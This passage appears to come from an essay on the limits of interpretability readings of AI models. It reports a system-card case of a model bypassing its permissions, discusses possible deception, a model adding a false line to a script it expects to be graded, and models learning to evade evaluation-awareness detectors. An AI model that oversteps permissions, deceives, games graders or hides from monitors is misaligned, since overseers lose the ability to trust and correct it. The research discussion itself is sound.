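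Karvonen and colleagues also point out that a claim about belief often implies a claim about behaviour. One system card reported that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought the bypass was illegitimate, and a reading alone doesn't establish that. The reading may also come from after the act, when a model could represent a deception it hadn't intended beforehand. They recommend treating causal claims based on these readings as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. For the macro, one could tell the model that nobody will grade the script and see whether it still adds the false line.

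Their assessment predates Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Announcements*). Each new model needs its own checks because training changes activations. If developers train a model to lower its reading for evaluation awareness, a low reading afterwards is weaker evidence that the awareness is absent, since the model may have learned only to avoid the pattern the instrument detects.
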